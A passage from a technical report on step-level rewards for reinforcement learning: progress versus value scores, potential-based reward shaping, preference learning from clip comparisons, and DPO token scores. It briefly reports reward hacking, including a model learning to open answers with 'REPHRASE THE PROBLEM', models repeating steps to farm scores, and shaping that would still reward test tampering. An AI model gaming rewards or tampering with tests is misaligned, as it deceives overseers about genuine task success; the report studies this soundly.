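The product has the opposite bias, towards short solutions. Twenty steps that each score 0.95 have a product of 0.36, while ten weaker steps at 0.92 have a product of 0.43. The geometric mean, which takes the $T$-th root of the product, removes this effect. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, compared the two rules using the same Qwen PRM scores, with 32 candidate solutions to each question. The rules selected different solutions to 121 of 500 school-level questions and 216 of 500 competition questions, but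 accuracy barely changed. Both rules gave 447 correct answers on the school-level questions, while on the competition questions the product gave 372 and the geometric mean 369. In most cases where the rules disagreed, both selected solutions had correct answers. The choice of rule can therefore have a large effect on which reasoning a system selects without much effect on accuracy, which matters to anyone who intends to read the reasoning or train on it.

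### Adding up scores in training

Reinforcement learning maximizes a sum of rewards, so a score used as a reward has to make sense when added up. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines the process reward of a solution as this sum. (Some systems train on the minimum instead, which a later section covers.) An agent can raise a sum of values by adding idle steps. Ten idle steps at a state worth 0.9, such as listing the same directory repeatedly, add 9 to the total, while a program that works earns 1. Idle steps don't change the sum of progress scores, because each one scores 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.

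When Setlur and colleagues rewarded steps partly by their value under a second model, the model in training learned to open its answers with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". This step had a positive value but made no progress, because the second model was about as likely to solve the problem after the rephrasing as before it. The same thing happened in several training runs. The model could have earned more reward by answering correctly, but it didn't learn to do so.

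Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that progress does not have this fault. If we replace the task's rewards with the advantages of any policy $\mu$, good or bad, the policy that earns the most under the new rewards is also the best policy for the original task.

The proof rests on the same cancellation that made the four advantages of the program repair add up to 1 − 0.5. With no discounting, the advantages along a trajectory add up, on average, to the return minus the value of the starting state. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of a policy $\pi$ from the start, then

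$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t A^\mu(S_t, A_t)\right] = J(\pi) - J(\mu)$$

The number $J(\mu)$ is the same whichever policy $\pi$ is under consideration, so subtracting it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. (The next section deals with the wider family of rewards that cancel in this way.)

Action values don't cancel, and Jia and colleagues show the resulting harm in a task with two decisions. The agent first goes left or right, for no reward. On the left, the good action then gives a reward of 1 and the bad one gives 0. On the right, the good action gives 2/3 and the bad one gives 1/2. The best plan is to go left and take the good action. The policy $\mu$ that supplies the scores goes left but always takes the bad action, so under $\mu$ going left is worth 0 and going right is worth 1/2.

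| Plan | True return | Sum of action values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, good action | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Left, bad action | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Right, good action | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| Right, bad action | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

An agent that maximizes the summed action values goes right and earns 2/3, when it could have earned 1. The summed advantages equal the true returns because $\mu$ earns 0.

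This guarantee applies to the total over a whole trajectory, not to choosing each step by its own score. In the same example, going right has an advantage of 1/2 and going left has 0, so an agent that took the higher-scoring first step would choose wrongly even with perfect advantages. It also has to consider the rewards that follow.

The guarantee also weakens when the scores are only estimates. Suppose a learned reward differs from the true advantages by a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$. Jia and colleagues show that the best policy under this reward falls short of the true best by at most $2H\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $C \ge 1$ is a factor that grows if some policy can often reach situations that were rare in the data used to measure the error. For a task of 50 steps and an error of 0.01, this bound is at least 1. Returns in this analysis lie between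 0 and 1, so the bound is then uninformative. Real performance may be much better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a roughly accurate progress score is safe over long tasks.

### Measuring progress with a separate policy

In theory any policy $\mu$ can supply the advantages, but some are of little use because their step scores contain no information beyond the outcome. If $\mu$ fails from every state, all its values are 0, and the only nonzero advantage is the 1 for a final step that succeeds. If $\mu$ succeeds from every unfinished state, all its values are 1, and the only nonzero advantage is the −1 for a final step that fails.

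Setlur and colleagues, at Google and Carnegie Mellon University, worked on this choice in 2024. PRMs with automatic labels had until then estimated values, and as training rewards they had improved on outcome reward models by only 1 to 2%. The researchers proposed measuring progress under a separate policy, which they called a prover, and scoring each step by

$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha A^\mu(s,a)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\mu$ is the prover and $\alpha$ sets how much progress counts. They named a model that predicts $A^\mu$ a process advantage verifier.

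The prover has to differ from the policy in training because a policy gradient already weights each action by the policy's own advantage. Adding that advantage again makes the gradient larger without changing its direction, while a separate prover adds new information. This is consistent with the results of VinePPO, the method from the previous section, which improved training by estimating the policy's own advantages more accurately and so removing errors from the ordinary gradient.

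A good prover, on this account, has to tell the policy's possible next steps apart, and its judgement of them must not clash too badly with the policy's own prospects. One simple way to make one is to let the policy try $K$ times and keep a correct attempt if there is one. A step that the policy completes successfully with probability $q$ then has the value

$$Q^\mu = 1 - (1 - q)^K$$

Suppose a weak policy succeeds with probability 0.05 after one step and 0.15 after another, a gap of 0.10. For a prover that gets four attempts with this policy, the probabilities are 0.19 and 0.48, a gap of 0.29. With 32 attempts they are 0.81 and 0.99, and the gap shrinks to 0.19. With enough attempts, the prover almost always succeeds after either step, so its success rate no longer distinguishes them. Extra attempts can also shrink the gap when the policy is already competent. In the program repair example,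 the bad edit lowers the value by 0.6 for the agent itself but by only 0.41 for a prover with four attempts.

The experiments supported this account. Setlur and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on competition mathematics using beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps those with the best scores. For the smallest model, a prover with four attempts worked better than one with two or 32. The largest model did better with the 9-billion-parameter model as prover than with itself, so a prover need not be stronger than the policy it helps. Setlur and colleagues also derive their two conditions from a lower bound on how much each update improves the policy, but the printed proof of that bound reverses a sign, so the experiments are the better evidence.

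Beam search with progress scores was more than 8% more accurate than sampling complete solutions and ranking them with an outcome reward model. It was also 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient according to the paper's abstract, or 5 to 10 times according to its results section. Some of this advantage could come from the beam search itself, since the outcome model ranked only finished solutions. A comparison between two beam searches gives better evidence about the progress scores. Adding progress to the value scores made the search about eight times as efficient for the 9-billion-parameter model.

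In reinforcement learning, the final accuracy of the two smaller models was over 7% higher with progress scores than with outcome rewards alone, and they reached the same accuracy about six times as fast. The trained models also solved some problems that the original model had failed in 256 attempts. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to exploration, since progress scores can encourage the useful steps in a failed solution even though outcome rewards discourage all of them.

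Later researchers have questioned that last feature and looked for better labels. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that positive step rewards on failed solutions can distort training. Its method subtracts the average step bonus among the failed solutions, so the scores rank failures against one another without rewarding failure overall. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) derives labels from how far a step moves the model towards the known answer. On PRMBench, a test of step-level judgement, its PRM scored 11% above one trained on progress labels and 22% above one trained on value labels. Progress labels therefore beat value labels again, this time at judging steps rather than finding answers.

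Other reward models combine these quantities. The survey by Zheng and colleagues describes BiRM, which estimates both the correctness of the steps so far and the chance of future success. A later section of this report describes a model for software agents that scores both promise and progress. The survey also describes ProgRM, which uses "progress" in yet another sense, to mean the share of the task that is complete.

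### Whose chance of success?

A step's value label depends on which policy continues from the step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes the two usual labeling methods, which both have a policy continue from the step $K$ times. A soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. A hard label is 1 if any of them does, and 0 otherwise.

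The average hard label is $1 - (1 - q)^K$, the chance that at least one of $K$ continuations succeeds. This is the same formula as for a prover with $K$ attempts. With eight continuations, the state after the bad edit would get a hard label of 1 about 83% of the time, even though the agent usually fails from there. A PRM trained on such labels therefore learns whether the policy can still succeed, rather than how likely it is to succeed.

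Value scores go out of date as training changes the policy. Suppose the repair agent gets better at noticing its own mistakes, so that its chance of success is 0.9 before the bad edit and 0.7 after it. The edit now lowers that chance by 0.2, where it used to lower it by 0.6. A PRM trained on the old agent would still give the later state a score of 0.2, and a system that abandoned runs with low scores would throw away attempts that would mostly have succeeded.

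An outdated score does less damage when it is used as a progress reward. Jia and colleagues' theorem holds for any fixed policy, including one the agent has long since surpassed. In Setlur and colleagues' experiments, the policy in training became stronger than its provers within a few updates, yet the fixed progress scores kept helping. The researchers expected that updating the prover during training would help more, but they didn't test this, and they left open how to choose a good prover for a policy that keeps changing.

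The greater danger is that the trained policy starts to write text unlike the PRM's training data, so that the PRM's estimates become wrong even for the original prover. One remedy is to keep training the PRM. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, a method that updates the reward model on solutions from the current policy and needs only the outcome of each solution. Whether a step is correct depends less on the policy, since a wrong sum stays wrong whichever policy continues from it, but a model that predicts correctness can also be wrong about unfamiliar text.

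## Can step rewards be added without changing which behaviour is best?

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to guide learning towards an already defined goal. Rewarding progress, the obvious method, can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't penalize it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, because it collected the reward again on the part of each lap that approached the goal.

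Klassen (2016) illustrates the problem in a set of lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, with a row of four positions and a goal at the end. Each move earns −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. If each step towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = +1. Without discounting, an agent that moves back and forth forever then earns more than one that reaches the goal. Subtracting 3 for each step back fixes this, because the two steps then total −2, as they did without the bonus.

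### The policy invariance theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a theorem. The designer picks any function $\Phi$, called a potential, that gives each state a number, and adds to the reward for each step

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s$ is the state before the step and $s'$ the state after it. Every policy that is optimal with the added rewards is also optimal without them, and vice versa.

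The proof adds up the extra rewards along a trajectory of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(S_{t+1}) - \Phi(S_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(S_T) - \Phi(S_0)$$

The potential of each state in between is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so it cancels. The starting potential $\Phi(S_0)$ doesn't depend on what the agent does. If the task never ends, the other remaining term shrinks to zero, as long as $\gamma < 1$ and the potential is bounded. If the task ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, shaping subtracts the same $\Phi(S_0)$ from the return of every policy.

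The same sum can start from any later state, which gives

$$Q'^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s), \qquad V'^{\pi}(s) = V^\pi(s) - \Phi(s)$$

where the primes mark the shaped task. Subtracting one from the other shows that shaping leaves every advantage exactly as it was. As Klassen points out, these identities hold for all policies, so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped task is nearly optimal for the original one too.

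The theorem also explains why the agent no longer benefits from circling. When $\gamma = 1$, the added rewards around any loop sum to exactly zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives this as the reason, but it doesn't hold with discounting, where a loop of $k$ steps from state $s$ adds $(\gamma^k - 1)\Phi(s)$, which is a gain if the potential is negative. Later steps cancel this gain, because the total over the whole trajectory is still $-\Phi(S_0)$.

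Ng and colleagues proved that this form is also necessary, in the sense that any other reward added to transitions between states makes a worse policy look best in some task. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that this applies to bonuses that must be safe in every environment. In one known task, many other bonuses are harmless, such as a small reward for an action that is already the best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterizes all the reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies. Bahrpeyma also describes a wider family for tasks that end, in which the designer may add any bonus as long as later deductions fully cancel it before the end.

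### Choosing a potential

The ideal potential equals the value of each state under the best policy. The shaped value of every state would then be zero, and an agent could choose well by looking one step ahead. Nobody has this function before solving the task, so Ng and colleagues tested rough estimates of it.

Their first test was a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each move earned a reward of −1 and went in the intended direction with probability 0.8, otherwise in a random direction. An agent heading for the goal gets about 0.8 squares closer per move, so the researchers estimated a square's value as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8. With this estimate as the potential, a successful move towards the goal earns −1 + 1.25 = +0.25 and a move away earns −1 − 1.25 = −2.25. They compared shaping with this potential, shaping with half this potential, and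 no shaping.

In the second test, the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

where $n$ is the number of flags collected and $t$ estimates how many steps it would take to go straight to the goal. Each flag raises the potential by a fifth of $t$. The state records which flags the agent already has, so it can't earn this rise twice. Klassen concludes from the experiments that potentials can help designers find useful shaping rewards in practice.

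### The program repair with shaping

For the program repair, let the potential be the chance of success while the task is running and zero once it ends, with $\gamma = 1$.

| Action | Reward from the test | Change in potential | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the right file | 0 | 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Making the bad edit | 0 | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Noticing and repairing it | 0 | 0.9 − 0.2 = +0.7 | +0.7 |
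| Submitting | 1 | 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 | +0.1 |

The shaped rewards add up to +0.5, which is the outcome (1) minus the starting potential (0.5). A trajectory that fails the test totals −0.5, whatever its intermediate steps.

When the potential is the value function of some policy $\mu$, the shaped reward for an action is, on average, that action's advantage under $\mu$. Jia and colleagues' theorem about advantages, from the previous section, is therefore a special case of the 1999 result.

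The potential doesn't have to be accurate. Suppose a poor reward model assigns 0.9 to the state after the bad edit, when the true chance of success is 0.2. The edit earns +0.1 immediately. From there, the agent can expect 0.2 from the test but must give back the potential of 0.9, so its expected further reward is −0.7. The edit is worth 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6 in all, which is its correct advantage, so the error in the potential only delays the penalty.

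### Why the final potential must be zero

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which the agent chooses between two final states. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of zero, the shaped rewards are $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the final state with no reward whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1. The leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(S_T)$ causes this because the agent's actions determine which state the trajectory ends in.

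The potential has to be zero wherever a trajectory stops, including at a time limit. Withholding the shaping reward on the last step doesn't solve the problem, since the same differences in potential can arise one step earlier. If a time limit stopped the repair agent just after it had fixed its edit, the agent would have to lose 0.9, leaving it with the same total of −0.5 as any other failure.

This condition is easy to miss. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, trained a reward model to judge the quality of reasoning in correct solutions, and gave a language model the reward

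$$r = r_v\,(1 - \alpha + \alpha q)$$

where $r_v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $q$ is the quality score scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\alpha = 0.2$. They present a proof that this reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, with the quality score as the potential. But the potential of the finished response isn't zero in their derivation. What remains after the cancellation is a bonus for quality, which differs from response to response.

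The claim of invariance therefore fails. Under $r_v$ alone, every policy that always answers correctly is optimal, while the new reward favours those with the highest quality scores. When the model can't get everything right, the new reward can favour a less accurate policy. A policy that is right 90% of the time with $q = 0.1$ earns 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.738 on average, while one that is right 80% of the time with $q = 0.9$ earns 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.784. The reward may still be a good one, even though the policy invariance theorem doesn't justify it. It raised average accuracy on science and mathematics benchmarks by about 2 to 4 percentage points over training on correctness alone, in all three models.

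### Shaping as a head start

If potential-based shaping doesn't change the goal, its benefit has to come from the way the agent learns. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, made this precise for Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every state. One learner starts with the table $Q_0(s,a)$ and receives shaping rewards. Another receives none but starts with $Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$. Given the same experiences, both compute the same error at their first update:

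$$r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_0(s',a') - Q_0(s,a)$$

The two potentials enter the first learner's update through the shaping reward and the second learner's update through its starting table. The updates are equal, so the tables still differ by $\Phi(s)$ afterwards, and the same argument applies to every later update. This difference is the same for all actions in a state, so both learners behave identically under any rule that chooses actions by comparing their values, including the usual exploration rules.

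In the repair example, shaping has the same effect as starting the agent with an estimate that every action is worth 0.8 once it has read the right file. The agent then corrects this estimate from experience. A good initial estimate saves time, but Wiewiora notes that if the initial values are too low, the time needed to reach a goal for the first time may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high, the time grows only polynomially in deterministic environments.

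The equivalence is exact when values are stored in a table, but not when a neural network approximates them. Bahrpeyma cites 2025 experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential improved deep reinforcement learning, although in the idealised theory the constant makes no difference. The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists learning 5 to 50 times faster among the theorem's guarantees.

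### Teaching a robot to run

Experiments are needed to show how much potential-based shaping helps a large neural policy. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained a policy controlling ten leg joints to make a simulated humanoid robot run at commanded speeds. The basic rewards covered speed, smooth movement and staying within the robot's physical limits. The researchers added three common shaping terms, for an upright body, a body height of 0.60 metres and symmetrical legs, and tested them in two versions. The direct version rewarded the robot at every moment for good posture. The potential-based version used the same terms as potentials and rewarded only changes in them.

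Over ten training runs of each kind, the potential-based version learned slightly faster and ended with slightly more of the basic reward. Its results also varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 without shaping. Robots trained without shaping tended to run with their legs turned inward, and both kinds of shaping corrected this.

The larger difference appeared when the researchers varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. With large weights, direct shaping produced robots that earned the posture rewards but ran less well. The reward for staying upright did the most harm, since a running body leans and sways. Potential-based shaping was far less sensitive to the weights. Even at the tuned weights, the directly shaped robots kept their bodies at an average height of 0.596 metres, close to the target,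 while those trained with potential-based shaping averaged 0.639 metres. The potential-based rewards evidently guided learning with less effect on the final posture, as one would expect from the theorem.

The experiment did not meet the theorem's conditions exactly. Training was unstable with the discount in the shaping term, so Jeon and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1 there and kept 0.99 elsewhere. The resulting reward splits into two parts:

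$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[0.99\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + 0.01\,\Phi(s')$$

The first part is true potential-based shaping, and the second is direct shaping at a hundredth of the weight, so the robots still had a slight incentive to hold the recommended posture.

### Language models

Several papers from 2026 apply the theorem to language models. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a policy to control the software around a fixed language model, states the theorem for agents with a final potential of zero. Its experiments set the potential to zero everywhere, so they don't test shaping. *TACO* (2026) credits tool use with the change in a probe's outcome reward between two points in a trajectory. It uses the theorem to argue for this form of credit but claims no guarantee for the full method, because the probe only approximates a state's value and training doesn't apply the credit as an exact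 per-step reward.

Whether shaping helps depends on the training algorithm. GRPO compares responses that all start from the same state, so with $\gamma = 1$ shaping lowers every total by the same $\Phi(S_0)$. Subtracting the group's average removes this constant, so shaping has no effect. A step bonus that does change these comparisons can't be potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero. Giving each action the sum of the rewards from that step onwards doesn't help much either, because the bad edit would still receive +0.2, as it did with generalized advantage estimation at $\lambda = 1$. To benefit from shaping, an algorithm has to give more weight to the rewards that come soon after an action, or learn values from them.

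Training often changes the potential as well. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes using a model of response length as a potential for individual tokens. It recommends keeping the potential fixed, because the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) instead keeps improving its potential during training, citing a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko that allows this. Bahrpeyma's account of that theorem partly reconciles the two positions. The potential may change as long as the same number is added when the agent enters a state and subtracted when it leaves. If a designer recalculates only one of these numbers for stored trajectories, they no longer cancel.

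One published method learned a changing potential from arbitrary advice about which actions to take. It was claimed to guarantee that the best policy would stay the same if the potential started at zero. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that this was wrong. The potential depended on the action as well as the state, so the term left over after the cancellation could favour one action over another. Correcting for this restored the guarantee, but good advice then no longer sped up learning. They proposed instead letting the advice bias the agent's choices directly and gradually reducing that bias to zero.

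Language models can also write the shaping rewards. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), a language model writes a function that measures progress, and the method uses this function as a potential. Mistakes in the function can therefore slow learning but can't change which policy is best. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies generated rewards that aren't based on a potential, and it doesn't claim that they leave the best policy unchanged. Even a bonus that the agent can earn only once may change which trajectory it prefers.

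Most learned step scores lack this protection, because developers usually add the scores themselves to the reward. Language models have learned to repeat steps to collect more of these scores, as a later section describes. A developer could turn any process reward model into a potential by rewarding the change in its score and setting the final score to zero. But this preserves the outcome reward's faults as well as its merits. If the repair agent could pass the test by tampering with it, potential-based shaping would still reward tampering as much as a genuine repair. Discouraging tampering requires a reward that changes which behaviour is best.

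## Can step rewards be recovered from judgements of whole trajectories?

Reward shaping starts from a reward that someone has already defined. Few people could write a formula for a good backflip, but almost anyone can tell a good attempt from a bad one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot to do backflips. They asked people to choose between short video clips and used those choices to learn a reward for every step.

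### Learning a reward from pairs of clips

The method runs three processes at once. The policy acts and trains by ordinary reinforcement learning on rewards that a neural network predicts. The system picks pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a person says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. The network trains on all the choices collected so far.

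The network gives every step a reward $\hat r(s,a)$. The Bradley-Terry formula then links the choice between clips $c_1$ and $c_2$ to the sums of these rewards:

$$P(c_1 \succ c_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t \in c_1} \hat r(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{t \in c_2} \hat r(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random, because people make some mistakes however clear the difference is.

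A choice between two clips does not show which step made one better. The training loss raises the reward of every step in the preferred clip by the same amount and lowers the reward of every step in the other. Only averaging over many comparisons corrects this equal credit. Shorter clips divide the credit among fewer steps, but they are harder to judge. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame, and that single frames would have required many more comparisons for the same result.

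On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward. When a program that knew the true reward made the comparisons instead, 1,400 of them gave slightly better results than the true reward itself, perhaps because the learned reward was also high for behaviour that usually comes before a high true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were mixed. In the racing game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained the standard way because people favoured any progress towards passing another car, but in Qbert it never got past the first level. Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

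The comparisons had to continue throughout training. When they all came from the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. Robometer, which a later section describes, applies trajectory comparisons to robots.

### Do people judge rewards or decisions?

The formula above assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this the partial return model and argue that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. Their alternative is the regret model:

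$$P(c_1 \succ c_2) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(c_2) - \text{regret}(c_1)\big)$$

$$\text{regret}(c) = \sum_{t \in c} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Here $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the values under the best policy. The regret of a step is the expected return the agent loses by taking it instead of the best action, so it equals the negative of the advantage under the best policy. A clip with no mistakes has a regret of zero.

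Suppose an agent loses 1 point per move until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two moves towards the goal, and another shows two moves directly away from it. Both clips earn −2, so the partial return model predicts that people will choose each clip equally often. Each move away loses two points, one for the move and one for undoing it, so the clips have regrets of 0 and 4, and the regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip about 98% of the time. Knox and colleagues also describe a car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and another car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The partial return model predicts that people will prefer the car that is about to crash, because it has not lost any points yet.

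To test the models on people, the researchers taught subjects a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid and asked them to choose between clips of it. The final dataset had 1,812 choices by 50 people. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the partial return model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 57%, and the partial return model about 54%. The regret model fits better, but neither predicts individual choices well.

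The regret model also produced near-optimal policies more often when it learned from about 90 choices or fewer. With about 180 or more, both models always did. Some of these choices came from a second round of data collection, which the researchers added to help the partial return model. Without that round, the partial return model's policies were worse than acting at random.

The regret model has practical drawbacks, because $V^*$ and $Q^*$ depend on the reward and change whenever its estimate does. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the partial return model remains attractive for its simplicity. Regret can also overlook mistakes. In the program repair example, the best policy would always undo the bad edit. If undoing it doesn't reduce the return, the value under that policy is 1 both before and after the edit, so the edit has no regret, though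 most people would probably mark it down.

If people do judge by regret, a developer who assumes they judge by partial return will learn the best policy's advantages and mistake them for rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this confusion. By the theorem of Jia and colleagues, using exact advantages as rewards would do no harm. Estimates are riskier because the best actions all have an advantage of zero, so a small positive error in the estimate for a repeatable action gives the agent a reason to repeat it forever.

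The two models make the same predictions if the environment has no randomness and both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end of the task. Complete responses to the same prompt meet these conditions. The objection therefore matters for clips from the middle of a robot's movements, but not for the usual comparisons between chatbot answers.

### What comparisons cannot determine

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much an unlimited number of comparisons would reveal, assuming that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. If people compare fragments of any length from anywhere in the task, their choices determine the reward of every possible step. If they compare only complete trajectories from the start, their choices determine the reward only up to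 potential-based shaping, with the same potential in every starting state. (The rewards of steps that the agent can never reach also remain unknown.)

The program repair shows what this means for step scores. Both of these rewards fit any set of comparisons between complete attempts equally well:

| Reward | Reading | Bad edit | Repair | Submitting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
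| Shaped by the chance of success | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1 |

The potential in the second row is zero at the start and end of an attempt and equals the chance of success in between. Every attempt gets the same total under both rewards, so comparing totals cannot distinguish the two rewards. If a model trained on such comparisons gives the bad edit a low score, that score depends on how the developer built the model as well as on the data.

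According to Skalse and colleagues, ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. Shaping the rewards or multiplying them all by the same positive number is harmless for finding the best policy, because neither changes which policy is best. Shaping does matter when the aim is to find the mistake in a trajectory, since only one row of the table marks the bad edit as a mistake.

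Some ambiguities do change the best policy. Knox and colleagues give the example of a safe action that earns 0 and a risky one that leads with equal probability to a loss of 10 or a win. A person who never makes mistakes prefers the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. The risk is worth taking only if the win is worth more than 10. Inconsistent choices can supply the missing information, because people make fewer mistakes when the difference is larger. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person would choose the safe result over a win of 9 about once in 8,000 comparisons, and over a win of 11 about once in 60,000. Nobody collects enough data to measure that, and Skalse and colleagues warn that their results depend heavily on the exact form of the noise. (A later section covers how many labelled trajectories learning requires.)

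Adding a constant to every step's reward also doesn't change which of two equally long clips has the higher total, so comparisons between such clips cannot be used to determine the constant. This matters in tasks that can end early. If the reward for each step before reaching a goal changes from −1 to +1, the best policy is never to reach it. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing early endings from their tasks, although their stated reason was that such endings give away information about the goal.

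### Token scores from a language model

One way of building the model settles the ambiguity between these rewards automatically. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, begin with the usual objective for training a language model on a reward, which includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left( r(s_t,a_t) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} \right)\right]$$

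The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the language model before this training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A standard result gives the policy that maximizes this objective:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $s'$ is the text after adding token $a$, and $V^*$ is now the best achievable future reward after subtracting the penalty. The optimal policy makes a token more probable than the reference model does if the token improves the prospects of the response. Taking logarithms gives

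$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

The right-hand side is the reward plus potential-based shaping, with $V^*$ as the potential and $\gamma = 1$. The log-ratio on the left is therefore a token-level reward with the same best policy as $r$. Under this objective, it is also the token's advantage. With $\beta = 0.05$, a token whose probability doubled in training gets a reward of $0.05 \times \log 2 \approx 0.035$.

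Over a complete response the intermediate values cancel, and $V^*$ is zero at the end, which leaves

$$\sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = \sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_0)$$

Two responses to the same prompt share the term $V^*(s_0)$, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one total from the other. A developer can then replace rewards with log-ratios and fit the language model directly to people's choices. This is direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that needs no separate reward model. DPO was first derived for whole responses, but Rafailov and colleagues show that the trained model also contains a score for every token.

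The researchers give a handful of examples as evidence that these scores find mistakes. In one, they changed two details in a correct summary of a post about a job offer, raising the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and changing the position from entry level to management. The token scores picked out both errors and hardly changed elsewhere. In another test, a search that kept the five most probable partial summaries raised the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries by 10 to 15%. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and worse, which the researchers took as a sign that the search was exploiting errors in the implied reward.

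The derivation does not show that the token scores match what people value. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every language model is the optimal policy for some reward, so a badly trained model also has token scores that satisfy the equations. Whether the scores match what people value depends on the training data and on how well the model generalizes from it.

### Training on right-or-wrong labels

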